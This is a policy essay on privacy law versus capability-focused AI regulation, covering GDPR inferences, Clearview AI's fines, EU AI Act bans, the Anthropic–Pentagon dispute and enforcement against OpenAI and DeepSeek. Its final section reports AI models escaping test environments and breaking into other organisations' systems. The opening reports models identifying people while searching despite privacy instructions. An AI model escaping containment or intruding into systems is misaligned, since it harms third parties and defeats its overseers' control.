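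Restricting the models had limited success too. When the researchers instructed them to respect privacy, accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had found it while searching. This is a problem for capability-focused rules because a test that checks only final answers could pass a system whose search records contain the person's identity.

Cheaper identification also changes how much data the GDPR covers, because whether data is anonymous depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify people. Few companies would have paid an investigator to spend hours on each forum user, but many could afford a few dollars. Data that a company could once treat as anonymous may therefore become personal data as models improve, which would give regulators more to supervise.

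### Three proposed repairs

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, then at Oxford, proposed a "right to reasonable inferences" in 2019. It would apply to inferences that are important to a person, hard to verify, and either invasive of privacy or damaging to reputation. Before using one, a company would have to show that the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, that the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision, and that the method is accurate and statistically reliable. The person could then challenge the inference.

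Suppose the credit agency uses Lena's posts to infer that she has depression, and lowers her score. The reliability test alone might stop this. Suppose also that 500 of 10,000 applicants have depression, and that the model is right about 85% of those who have it and 85% of those who don't. It would correctly flag 425 people but also flag 1,425 who are not depressed, so only 23% of the people it flagged would have depression. The agency would struggle to defend that as a reliable basis for refusing loans.

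A more accurate model would pass this test, and the agency might have evidence that depression predicts missed payments. Lena would then have to argue that lenders should not use illness this way even if it predicts default. Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal allows that argument, which Article 22 mostly does not, but a regulator or legislature would still have to decide which inferences are acceptable. Lena also could not challenge an inference she never learned about, so the agency's duty to justify it beforehand matters more than her right to challenge it.

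Rainer Mühlhoff, a philosopher, and Hannah Ruschemeier, a legal scholar, want to extend purpose limitation to trained models. At present, a developer may be able to anonymise its training data, train a model and then let others use it for a purpose that the people in the data never expected. Under their proposal, the original purpose would still bind the model even if the model contained no personal data. A hospital that trained a model on patients' speech to detect depression early could not sell it to Lena's credit agency.

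This would work well for a model with one clear purpose, but much less well if the agency gave Lena's posts to a general-purpose chatbot and asked about her health, because such a model has no single purpose to enforce. A regulator could instead forbid particular uses, such as inferring illness for credit scoring, but that rule would govern use and would not need to mention training.

In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), the American legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues that the law concentrates on the relation between a person and the company collecting their data, and neglects how data connect people to each other. For example, Lena's score depends largely on how other borrowers with similar characteristics repaid their loans, and her own record could affect the score of a stranger who resembles her.

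Viljoen therefore wants democratic institutions to decide which data a company or public body may collect and how it may use them, taking account of everyone the data affect. Zeide similarly calls for protecting groups as well as individuals. A public body might, for example, allow credit agencies to use repayment history but not postcodes or social media posts. It could also require the collection of some data that individuals would not choose to provide, such as data for detecting discrimination.

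This account explains Lena's problem better than one based on consent, and it would let the law deal with a harmful pattern once instead of waiting for each applicant to complain. It offers her less help with an error in her own score, so she would still need the rights to an explanation and correction. Collective decisions could also go against her. If using postcodes raises most borrowers' scores and lowers hers, the majority may well vote to keep using them.

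## Facial recognition and government surveillance

Facial recognition should be an easier case for privacy law than credit scoring. It can't work without data about people's bodies, and the GDPR treats biometric data used to identify someone as special category data. The system's purpose is to identify people, so there is no need to argue about whether it contains personal data.

### How a face search works

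A face search company starts by copying photographs from the web, along with the address of each page. Its software finds every face, straightens it and passes it through a neural network, which turns it into a list of numbers, often 512, called a template. Developers train the network on many pictures of each person, so that two photographs of the same woman produce similar templates even if she has aged or the light is poor.

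Suppose a police officer uploads a picture of an unknown man. The system makes a template from it and compares this with the stored ones, usually by a measure such as

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a and b are the two templates. A score near 1 means that the faces are very alike, and a score near 0 means that they have little in common. The officer receives a ranked list of the closest photographs with links to the pages they came from, which may give the man's name, employer and friends.

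A facial recognition search returns a list of candidates, which may not include the right person. If that person has never appeared online, a stranger will still rank first unless the company sets a minimum score. Large databases make this worse. *60 miliard tváří*, Vlačihová's article on Clearview AI and its rival PimEyes, gives a figure of 60 billion faces. If a system wrongly matched only one pair of faces in a billion, searching 60 billion would still return about 60 wrong matches. In 2022, police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid for thefts in Louisiana after a Clearview search misidentified him, and he spent almost a week in jail. EFF warns that such errors particularly affect Black people, and that even a perfect system would affect them more because police put more cameras where they live.

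Deleting a person from a facial recognition database is much easier than deleting her from a language model, because each face template is a separate record. But the company that runs the database may later copy a new photograph of her and add her again. To prevent this, it has to recognise her, so it must keep the template she wanted it to delete.

### Clearview AI and the European fines

Clearview, a New York company, built its database from social networks, news sites and other public pages, and sells searches mainly to police. In May 2021 activists complained about it to regulators in France, Austria, Italy, Greece and the United Kingdom, according to Fortune (2021). Clearview said it did not operate in the EU. The regulators replied that it monitored the behaviour of people there, so the GDPR applied, and that it had no legal basis for collecting images of their faces. Austria's regulator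 found the processing unlawful but imposed no fine. The other four fined Clearview, as did the Dutch regulator in 2024.

| Country | Fine | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2022 | €20 million | None by October 2025 |
| Greece, 2022 | €20 million | None by October 2025 |
| France, 2022–23 | €20 million, then €5.2 million for ignoring the first decision | None by October 2025 |
| Netherlands, 2024 | €30.5 million | None by October 2025 |
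| United Kingdom, 2022 | Just over £7.5 million | Under appeal |

PPC Land, a trade news site, puts Clearview's total fines at about €100 million. CyberInsider reported that, outside the UK, Clearview had neither paid nor stopped processing Europeans' data. The company has no establishment in the EU, as noyb points out in The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025), so regulators there have little to seize.

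The British fine has been in litigation for four years. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Information Commissioner, the UK regulator, had no jurisdiction over Clearview. A higher tribunal largely reversed this in October 2025, and the Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge a year later. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports the company's argument that an order to delete data could end its business. Clearview has an interest in exaggerating, but the argument is plausible because a photograph seldom reveals where its subject lives. The company might have to discard a great many faces to be sure of removing the British ones. A deletion order therefore threatens Clearview far more than a fine does, if anyone can enforce it.

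noyb has tried a different route. In October 2025 it filed a criminal complaint in Austria, which punishes some data protection violations as crimes. Prosecutors can pursue managers personally and use EU-wide procedures against them, so Clearview's executives could risk arrest when they travel to Europe.

European regulators had more success with Clearview's police customers than with Clearview itself, because a police force can't ignore its own country's regulator. Sweden's authority fined the national police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 because officers had used the service without a proper legal basis. Such decisions help explain why Clearview has no known police customers in the EU, but they don't protect a Swede whose face turns up in a search by police in Texas.

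### Biometric privacy law in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to obtain written consent before it collects a scan of someone's face. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation or $5,000 for each reckless one. A company that scanned a million residents without consent could owe $1 billion, more than four times the $225 million valuation that the parties to one lawsuit gave Clearview.

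The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under this law in 2020. Retailers and banks had tried the service before then, but in May 2020, with several lawsuits pending, Clearview told a federal court that it was closing the accounts of all its private customers. A 2022 settlement made much of this permanent by barring Clearview from giving most companies and individuals nationwide access to its database. It also barred Clearview from serving any state or local agency in Illinois, including the police, for five years, and gave Illinois residents a way to block their faces from search results.

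Of these remedies, the Illinois settlement most clearly changed what Clearview does. The European decisions demanded much more, but the Illinois claims threatened the company's survival in courts it could not ignore. They support EFF's insistence that a privacy law should let individuals sue. Still, the settlement left Clearview free to keep scraping photographs and selling searches to federal agencies and to police in other states, and the ban on serving Illinois agencies expires in 2027.

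A second settlement, for people seeking damages, would have changed less. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so the lawyers negotiated a 23% stake in the company for the people whose face images it had collected. The stake was worth about $52 million at the agreed valuation, and its holders would have gained from every new police contract. A federal appeals court rejected the deal in July 2026. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that the judges called its benefits "meager" and thought someone representing people across the country should have agreed to it first. According to Bilyk (2026), in *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say*, the judges also thought the lawyers had designed it largely to preserve their own chance of a large fee.

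Illinois's biometric privacy law has worked better against a company with money. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over its photo-tagging feature. In November 2021 it announced that it would shut the feature down and delete the face templates of more than a billion people, citing regulatory uncertainty as one reason. Illinois has since reduced companies' potential liability with a 2024 amendment that limits each person to one award per company, however many times the company scanned their face.

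Clearview is still in business. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, found that the Bureau of Indian Affairs, a federal agency, was using it and wanted six accounts for missing-person investigations. Some of Clearview's searches help people, which is why legislators have found it easier to restrict its private customers than the police.

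### The AI Act's two bans

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras, the method Clearview uses. The ban has no exception for the police. Companies can't claim a legitimate interest as a defense, and they risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. But the Act mainly covers systems that companies sell in the EU or whose results people use there, so it may not reach a New York company that scrapes European faces for American customers. The GDPR has a wider reach, though it has been hard to enforce against Clearview.

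The other ban stops police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack; and to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A country must first pass its own law allowing such facial recognition searches. The police then need approval from a court or an independent authority, although in an emergency they can start at once and apply within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the results. Police looking for an abducted girl at a railway station may search only for her, but the cameras have to scan every passenger to find her.

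The ban does not apply if the police record the station and search the footage later. The Act treats such searches as high-risk and generally requires authorisation for them, but lawmakers have postponed these duties until December 2027. A search the next morning can reveal as much about who attended a protest as a search during it.

Both bans restrict particular uses of AI, although the reasons for them come from privacy. According to the Act's preamble, scraping adds to a feeling of mass surveillance, and live recognition may discourage people from attending demonstrations. Neither ban depends on the data alone or on how capable the model is. A developer can copy the same photographs to train an image generator without breaking the scraping ban, though it must still comply with the GDPR. A police force can't escape the ban on live recognition by choosing a simpler system. Supporters of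 privacy law can fairly take credit for the idea behind the bans, but legislators had to prohibit particular uses to put it into effect.

### What governments can collect and buy

Clearview, a private company, has tried to defend itself using the GDPR's exemption for national security. According to Rijo (2026) in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, the company argues in its appeal that work for foreign police and security agencies falls outside the UK's version of the GDPR. Privacy International, a campaign group that intervened in the case, answers that only states can claim such protection. Rijo's account of Clearview's argument comes from Privacy International's submission to the court, and so from an opponent. If the court accepts the argument, a surveillance company could avoid British privacy law by choosing government customers.

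In the United States, the main protection against government surveillance is the Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to demand a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. But weather apps and games also record where phones go, and data brokers sell the records. Federal agencies maintain that buying data any business could buy is not a search, so an agent who lacks the evidence for a warrant can buy much the same information. According to the technology blog Techdirt, Immigration and Customs Enforcement buys both phone location data and Clearview's services.

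The House of Representatives voted to end these purchases in April 2024, when it passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199. The Senate never voted on the bill, which expired when that Congress ended. A Senate bill from the same year, by the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Mike Lee, combined a similar limit with other surveillance reforms and also failed. Guariglia was still asking Congress to act when he testified in June 2026. In 2025, Montana became the first state to restrict such purchases by its own agencies, but its law doesn't bind federal agencies.

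Congress has also been arguing over data that agencies compel companies to hand over. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies, including their messages to Americans. The FBI can read the American side without a warrant, according to EFF's Josh Richman on Techdirt. Guariglia (2026), in *Keep Pushing*, describes a bipartisan group that held out for a warrant requirement. On 11 June the House failed to pass even a short extension, Roll Call reported in *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, explains that letting the law expire would not have ended the collection at once, because a court approves the programme every year and companies must comply until the approval runs out.

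A strong consumer privacy law would help limit government purchases of personal data. EFF argues that if businesses held less data, there would be less for any government to "buy, steal, or compel". It doesn't expect this to be enough, and also wants Congress to close the data broker loophole. Both are necessary because a privacy law can exempt the government, as Illinois's biometric law does for state and local agencies and their contractors.

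### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 a dispute over a military contract raised the question of what AI could do with all this data. Anthropic's terms prohibited the Defense Department from using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute, drawing on a later court opinion. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. In early March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

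The department said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and that this was illegal anyway. If so, Anthropic's condition would not have prevented anything the department wanted to do. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointed out that the government can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. The two sides disagreed partly because the law allows a good deal that most people would call surveillance.

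Two courts reached different results under different statutes. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (ABC News, 2026). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion of Anthropic. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. The majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic asked the full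 court to rehear the case, and on 20 November *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court probably would.

Neither case decides which surveillance is lawful. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, welcomed the California ruling on the grounds that companies should not suffer for refusing to conduct mass surveillance. But a company's refusal protects the public only while the government has no other supplier. OpenAI made its own deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, although it later announced wording against domestic surveillance that also covered commercially bought data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that by September the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models.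 The AI Act would give Europeans no more protection, since it exempts purely military uses as well as national security.

### When better models read old data

Amodei's point applies well beyond the military. Privacy rules usually judge data by what they reveal when a company collects them, but better models can later reveal more from the same data. Until face search arrived, a stranger could identify hardly anyone in a party photograph from 2009. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues showed in 2013 that four approximate times and places were enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of 1.5 million phone users. Models can now also link such a trail to a name and work out what that person was probably doing, much as they do with ordinary text.

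Cost used to limit this kind of surveillance even where the law did not. If an analyst paid $50 an hour needed two hours for each person, a million profiles would cost $100 million. Lermen and colleagues' agent cost $1 to $4 per search, and at that rate a million profiles would cost $1 million to $4 million. An agency could then profile everyone who attended a march instead of a few suspects, using records it already owned and without breaking any rule on collection.

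This is a good argument that existing privacy law protects people less each year, but a weaker one for regulating models. An agency needs a model that can read records, match names and write summaries, which any useful AI office assistant can do. A capability evaluation that tests whether a model can help with weapons would not flag such a model, and a law that restricted these ordinary skills would restrict almost every use of AI. The model's own safeguards can help, as Claude's evidently did, but a presidential memo in June barred suppliers from modifying a model the military depends on unless the government approves the change.

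Civil liberties groups argue that surveillance law has to become stricter as models improve. If a company never keeps location records, no future model can analyze them. Where companies must keep records, as banks and phone companies do, a warrant requirement works the same way however capable the software is.

A ban on buying data or a limit on collecting it would not stop an agency from running newer AI models on records it already holds. Restricting that requires a rule on searching stored data, such as the warrant requirement that reformers want for the FBI's searches under Section 702. A House amendment to add that requirement failed on a 212–212 tie in April 2024.

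## How data protection law is enforced against AI companies

Data protection authorities' largest cases so far concern older practices, such as advertising and location tracking. Cases against AI companies follow the same procedures, which can take years.

### From complaint to payment

Suppose a woman in Vienna complains to Austria's data protection authority that a chatbot revealed her medical history. The chatbot's developer serves people across the EU and has its main European office in Dublin. The Austrian authority normally can't decide the case itself, so it passes the complaint to the developer's lead authority, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The EU designed this "one-stop-shop" so that a company would answer to one regulator instead of one in every member state. Google, Meta, Apple, TikTok and OpenAI have their main EU base in Ireland, so the DPC leads many of the most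 important cases. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, and any national authority can act against it.

After investigating, the DPC sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the authorities can't agree, the EDPB settles the dispute. In 2021 this process raised WhatsApp's fine from the €30–50 million the DPC had proposed to €225 million. The company can then appeal. Even if it doesn't, a court must confirm an Irish fine before it has to pay, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

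A case can stall at any of these stages. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* cites a complaint about Meta that noyb filed on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply. In January 2025, an EU court was still ruling on the DPC's duty to investigate it. In 2020, the DPC opened an inquiry into Google's use of location data, and it fined the company €403 million in September 2026. Duball reports in *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry* that the conduct was by then between six and eight years old.

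Part of the problem is workload. The Data Protection Commission had 295 staff at the end of 2025, according to its *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). Telecompaper's *DPC publishes annual report; new research into 'sharenting'* reports that the commission received 16,160 new cases from individuals that year, 45% more than the year before, and concluded 11,734. The commission also completed four large inquiries.

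noyb blames the DPC's attitude more than its workload. When Ireland appointed Niamh Sweeney, who had spent nearly eight years at Meta, as one of its three data protection commissioners in 2025, noyb said that a lobbyist for American technology companies was now policing them. Her former job is a fair reason for suspicion, but it can't explain delays that began years before she arrived.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

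OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, could act without waiting for Ireland's. On 20 March 2023 a software bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and parts of subscribers' credit card details. The Garante opened an investigation and on 30 March temporarily prohibited OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI then took ChatGPT offline there.

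According to the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that closed the investigation, the Garante agreed on 11 April to suspend the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions. OpenAI had to explain publicly how it used personal data for training, including data about people who had never used ChatGPT, and let them object. It had to correct false information about people or, if that was technically impossible, delete their data. It could no longer rely on its contract with users to justify training on their conversations, and had to use consent or legitimate interest instead. The other conditions included an age check and an information campaign in the Italian media.

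On 28 April, 29 days after the ban, OpenAI reported that it had met the seven conditions due that month, and it restored the service. It had published a privacy notice about training, created forms for objecting and started asking users for their date of birth. Anyone could check these changes, and people elsewhere in Europe could use one of the forms too.

The changes were fairly limited. OpenAI chose legitimate interest over consent as its legal basis, and it did not have to delete or retrain its models. It still had no method for correcting false statements about people and told the Garante that it was researching one. A child could pass the age check by typing a false date of birth.

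Still, few GDPR fines have changed a product as quickly as Italy's ban did. The ban immediately cut OpenAI off from about 1.8 million monthly users in the country, and the company could get them back by making manageable changes. The Cross-Border Data Forum also credits the European investigations with helping to persuade OpenAI to establish itself in the EU. The timing only partly supports this, because OpenAI had incorporated its Irish subsidiary on 24 March, six days before the ban.

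### The €15 million fine

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, about 1.58% of the company's worldwide turnover for 2023. Of this, €9 million was for failures on transparency, age checks and the legal basis for training. Another €320,000 was for not reporting the March 2023 leak to the Garante. The remaining €5.68 million was for running an inadequate information campaign, and the Garante ordered a new one lasting six months.

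More than a third of the fine was therefore for inadequate publicity, not for anything OpenAI had done with people's data. On the training charge, the Garante found only that OpenAI could not show it had identified a legal ground before it began training, which is different from finding that no legal ground was available.

OpenAI argued that it had been a small research organisation with no plans for a major consumer service, and that it had improved its practices quickly once ChatGPT became popular. The Garante replied that a company must comply before it starts processing data, whether or not its product succeeds. It considered OpenAI's negligence serious.

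### The annulment

By the time the Garante imposed the fine, OpenAI had a lead authority, the DPC. On 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings, the DPC recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its establishment in the EU. The Garante thought it could still punish violations that had ended before that date. It referred the continuing ones to the DPC, including the charge that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people.

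On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, annulled the whole decision. It relied on an EDPB opinion from 2019, under which pending cases move to the new lead authority when a company establishes itself in the EU. The opinion says that the question of moving a case arises "mainly" with continuing violations, and the court took this word to mean that cases about finished violations could move as well. On that reading, the Garante should have transferred the entire case in February 2024, as other national authorities had done with theirs. OpenAI had raised nine other objections, including to the findings on its training, but the court didn't need to decide them.

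The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026) presents the ruling as a victory for the firm's client, OpenAI. OpenAI won completely on jurisdiction, but the court did not find that it had complied with the GDPR. On jurisdiction, OpenAI reasonably argued that sorting violations into finished and continuing ones would give authorities too much discretion. The court agreed that this would create uncertainty for companies and could split a case between two authorities.

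Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, object that the court did not show that Ireland could punish what OpenAI did before it had any Irish establishment. They doubt it could, because a lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment in its country. If they are right, nobody can now punish violations that OpenAI committed and ended around ChatGPT's launch. Other companies could also launch from abroad, wait for national authorities to build their cases, and then open a European office before any authority reaches a final decision.

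This gap is serious but limited. A company that still has no legal ground for its training is committing a continuing violation, which the lead authority can pursue. National authorities can also still take urgent temporary measures, so a ban like the one in 2023 remains possible. But by March 2026 the transfers to Ireland had not led to a penalty.

The Garante could appeal the case to Italy's supreme court, the Court of Cassation, but by early December 2026 there were no reports that it had. imgpress' *La Cassazione rafforza i poteri del Garante privacy* (2026) describes three rulings in which the supreme court strengthened the Garante's position in disputes over procedural deadlines. Those rulings don't settle which country's authority has jurisdiction, which Christakis and Monga think the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide.

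Italy has fined other chatbot companies. In 2025 it fined Luka, which runs the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati* reports a fine of €158,000 for the company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters.

### Fines that companies have not paid

By September 2026 the DPC had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, of which companies had paid barely €20 million, or less than half of one percent, according to The Irish Times. The total includes the largest GDPR fine so far, €1.2 billion against Meta for transferring data to the United States. Meta is contesting that fine in the Irish courts.

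Regulators in other countries also have trouble defending large fines in court. A few days before the Rome ruling, a court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million fine that the country's data protection authority had imposed on Amazon in 2021 over targeted advertising. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but held that the authority had not properly assessed whether the company was at fault or whether the fine was proportionate. The EU's Court of Justice did not make clear that a fine requires intent or negligence until December 2023, more than two years after the authority fined Amazon. The authority can reassess the case, so Amazon may still have to pay a fine.

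Companies have a right to appeal fines, so an unpaid fine does not necessarily mean that enforcement has failed. A large company with European offices will find it hard to avoid paying if it loses its appeal. In OpenAI's case, the court suspended payment in March 2025 only on condition that OpenAI provide a bank guarantee for the full €15 million, so the Garante would have received the money if it had won. Clearview has no European establishment, which makes it easier for the company to avoid paying.

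A company may also change its conduct long before it pays a fine. The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026) notes that Google had already changed how it processes user data by the time it was fined. The inquiry may have encouraged the change, although Google could have had other reasons.

Delay does make a fine less of a deterrent. Suppose a company faces a fine of €100 million, has a 40% chance of overturning it, and won't have to pay for six years. If it can earn 8% a year on the money in the meantime, the expected cost today is

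0.6 × €100 million / 1.08⁶ ≈ €38 million.

A company that expects to gain more than €38 million from the violation would have a financial reason to go ahead, leaving aside harm to its reputation and any orders that come with the fine.

### Informal supervision in Ireland

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) deals with AI mostly by talking to companies before they launch products. It reviewed this work in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, published in September 2026. Companies that choose to take part describe a planned product, submit risk assessments and technical documents, and receive recommendations. Between 2021 and 2025 the DPC did this for about 180 AI products and services, from chatbots to facial recognition. According to Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, AI accounted for a quarter of the DPC's contacts with companies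 in May 2026, and generative AI for 79% of those AI contacts.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2026) says it has secured "significant improvements" in four areas: legal grounds, transparency, data minimisation and the protection of children. Transparency was the most persistent problem. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, reports that it came up in 72% of the supervision unit's decisions. Some notices were hard to find or described features the people concerned never used. Some companies deliberately withheld details, for instance to keep criminals from learning how to avoid a fraud detector. The DPC told companies that informing people after using their data does not make up for failing to inform them beforehand.

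This approach has an advantage over fines because a company can change a form or remove a source of data fairly easily before launch, whereas it may be impossible to remove the data from a finished model. Meta's pause in 2024 and the companies' promises in December 2026 not to train on private messages both followed discussions with the DPC.

But the review is weak evidence of how well supervision works in general, because the DPC is assessing its own performance and has a reason to emphasise its successes when critics keep pointing to unpaid fines. A recommendation doesn't prove that a company changed anything, and a company that did make changes might have made them anyway. The UK's regulator makes similar claims in ICO's *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026), which credits its work with changes at Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta. It says that an estimated 18 million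 AI users in the UK will benefit, but this figure includes everyone who uses AI, whether or not companies now treat their data differently.

Outsiders could judge these claims better if regulators published what a company had planned, what the regulator recommended and what the company launched. Researchers could also compare the European version of a product with the version sold elsewhere. The changes to ChatGPT in 2023 are more convincing evidence than the Irish review because the Garante published its conditions and users could see the results.

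Informal supervision also creates no precedent. A developer can't rely on advice the DPC gave to a competitor, and the DPC has said early contact does not amount to "advance approval", according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Headlines from the DPC's Annual Report 2024*. People whose data a product uses also can't challenge advice they never see.

### Italy's block on DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Garante asked the two companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek what personal data they collected, where they stored it and whether they used it for training. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

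The ChatGPT and DeepSeek cases show how much the outcome of a block depends on the company's response. OpenAI negotiated and returned within a month, but DeepSeek remained banned. The DeepSeek block protected Italians from further data collection through its service, without the Garante having to collect any money from China.

The Garante blocked DeepSeek's service for collecting personal data unlawfully, not because the regulator considered the model too capable. The block did not cover the models themselves, and DeepSeek has published the weights of its main ones, so an Italian business can download one and run it on its own computers without sending data to China.

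About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek in parallel, according to Christakis and Monga. They point out that if DeepSeek set up an EU establishment and had it recognised a month before one of those authorities fined the company, the Rome court's reasoning would invalidate that fine and every other one still pending.

### Measured effects on companies

Fines and bans affect few companies. To find out whether the GDPR changed how ordinary firms use data, economists have compared firms it covered with similar firms it mostly did not cover.

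In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Mert Demirer and colleagues (2024) used records from a large cloud computing provider to compare the storage and computing bought by EU firms and similar American firms before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the difference in how their purchases changed measures the law's effect. Two years later, EU firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than the comparison predicted. The researchers estimated that the GDPR had the same effect as a 20% rise in the cost of data.

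These effects are large, but the study had no information on which data were personal or whether the firms had used them harmfully. Some of the American firms also had European customers and had to follow the GDPR, which would make the measured difference too small.

In *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (2023), Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz studied a company that tracked visitors to online travel sites. Once visitors could opt out of tracking, the company observed 12.5% fewer consumers on EU sites, relative to sites outside the EU. But it could track the remaining consumers for longer, and they became more valuable to advertisers. The likely reason is that privacy-conscious people had previously deleted their cookies, so each of them looked like a series of new visitors. When they opted out instead, the company had cleaner records of everyone else. An opt-out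 can therefore protect the people who use it while making others easier to predict.

Some effects of the GDPR were short-lived. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) recorded which outside technology companies more than 27,000 websites used. A week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these companies for EU visitors, but by the end of 2018 the number had returned to its earlier level. The market also became more concentrated, because websites were more likely to drop small suppliers.

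The GDPR also hurt new products. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022), examines 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. It attributes the loss of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR and finds that the number of new apps fell by half. Other causes, such as changes in Google's own policies, are harder to rule out because the study compares the same store before and after the law.

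Most of these changes happened before authorities had imposed many large fines, so the money collected is a poor measure of the law's total effect. However, all four studies cover the years before ChatGPT. They show that firms stored less data and tracked fewer people, but they do not show that AI developers trained on less of the web.

### What better enforcement could fix

Some of these failures are easy to fix in principle. In November 2025, the EU adopted a regulation that sets deadlines for cross-border cases, usually 15 months for an investigation and longer for complex ones. It applies from April 2027 and should help with delays like those in the Google case, but it won't speed up appeals. Legislators could require companies to provide a guarantee for a fine while they appeal, as the Rome court did. They could also let the authority that opened a case finish it, at least for violations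 that ended before the company had an EU establishment. Fixing the Amazon problem doesn't require a new law, because authorities can examine negligence before they impose a fine, as the Garante did with OpenAI.

Other enforcement problems would remain under almost any privacy law. Regulators struggle to collect money from companies with no local assets, and large companies appeal large fines. Fines under laws on frontier models could run into the same difficulties. The problem of correcting false statements about people is harder to classify. The GDPR clearly covers such statements, but deadlines and larger fines won't help until developers can reliably correct a model.

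The Garante's nine conditions dealt with notices, objections, correction, legal grounds, children and publicity, and none concerned what ChatGPT could do. OpenAI could have met all nine and paid its fine in full without making the model any less able to help someone write malicious software. Similarly, DeepSeek could probably have kept its Italian users by complying with the GDPR, however dangerous its model was.

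## How regulation of model capabilities works

Supporters of capability-focused rules argue that some of the worst harms depend on what a model can do, regardless of whose data it was trained on. They add that these harms may be irreversible, and that so far only a few companies can build such models.

### The case for capability rules

Accidents at AI developers have strengthened the first part of this argument. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet during tests and got into other organisations' systems without permission. A data protection authority could investigate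 such a break-in if it exposed personal data. But the models got in because they could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and because their developers had not contained them properly.

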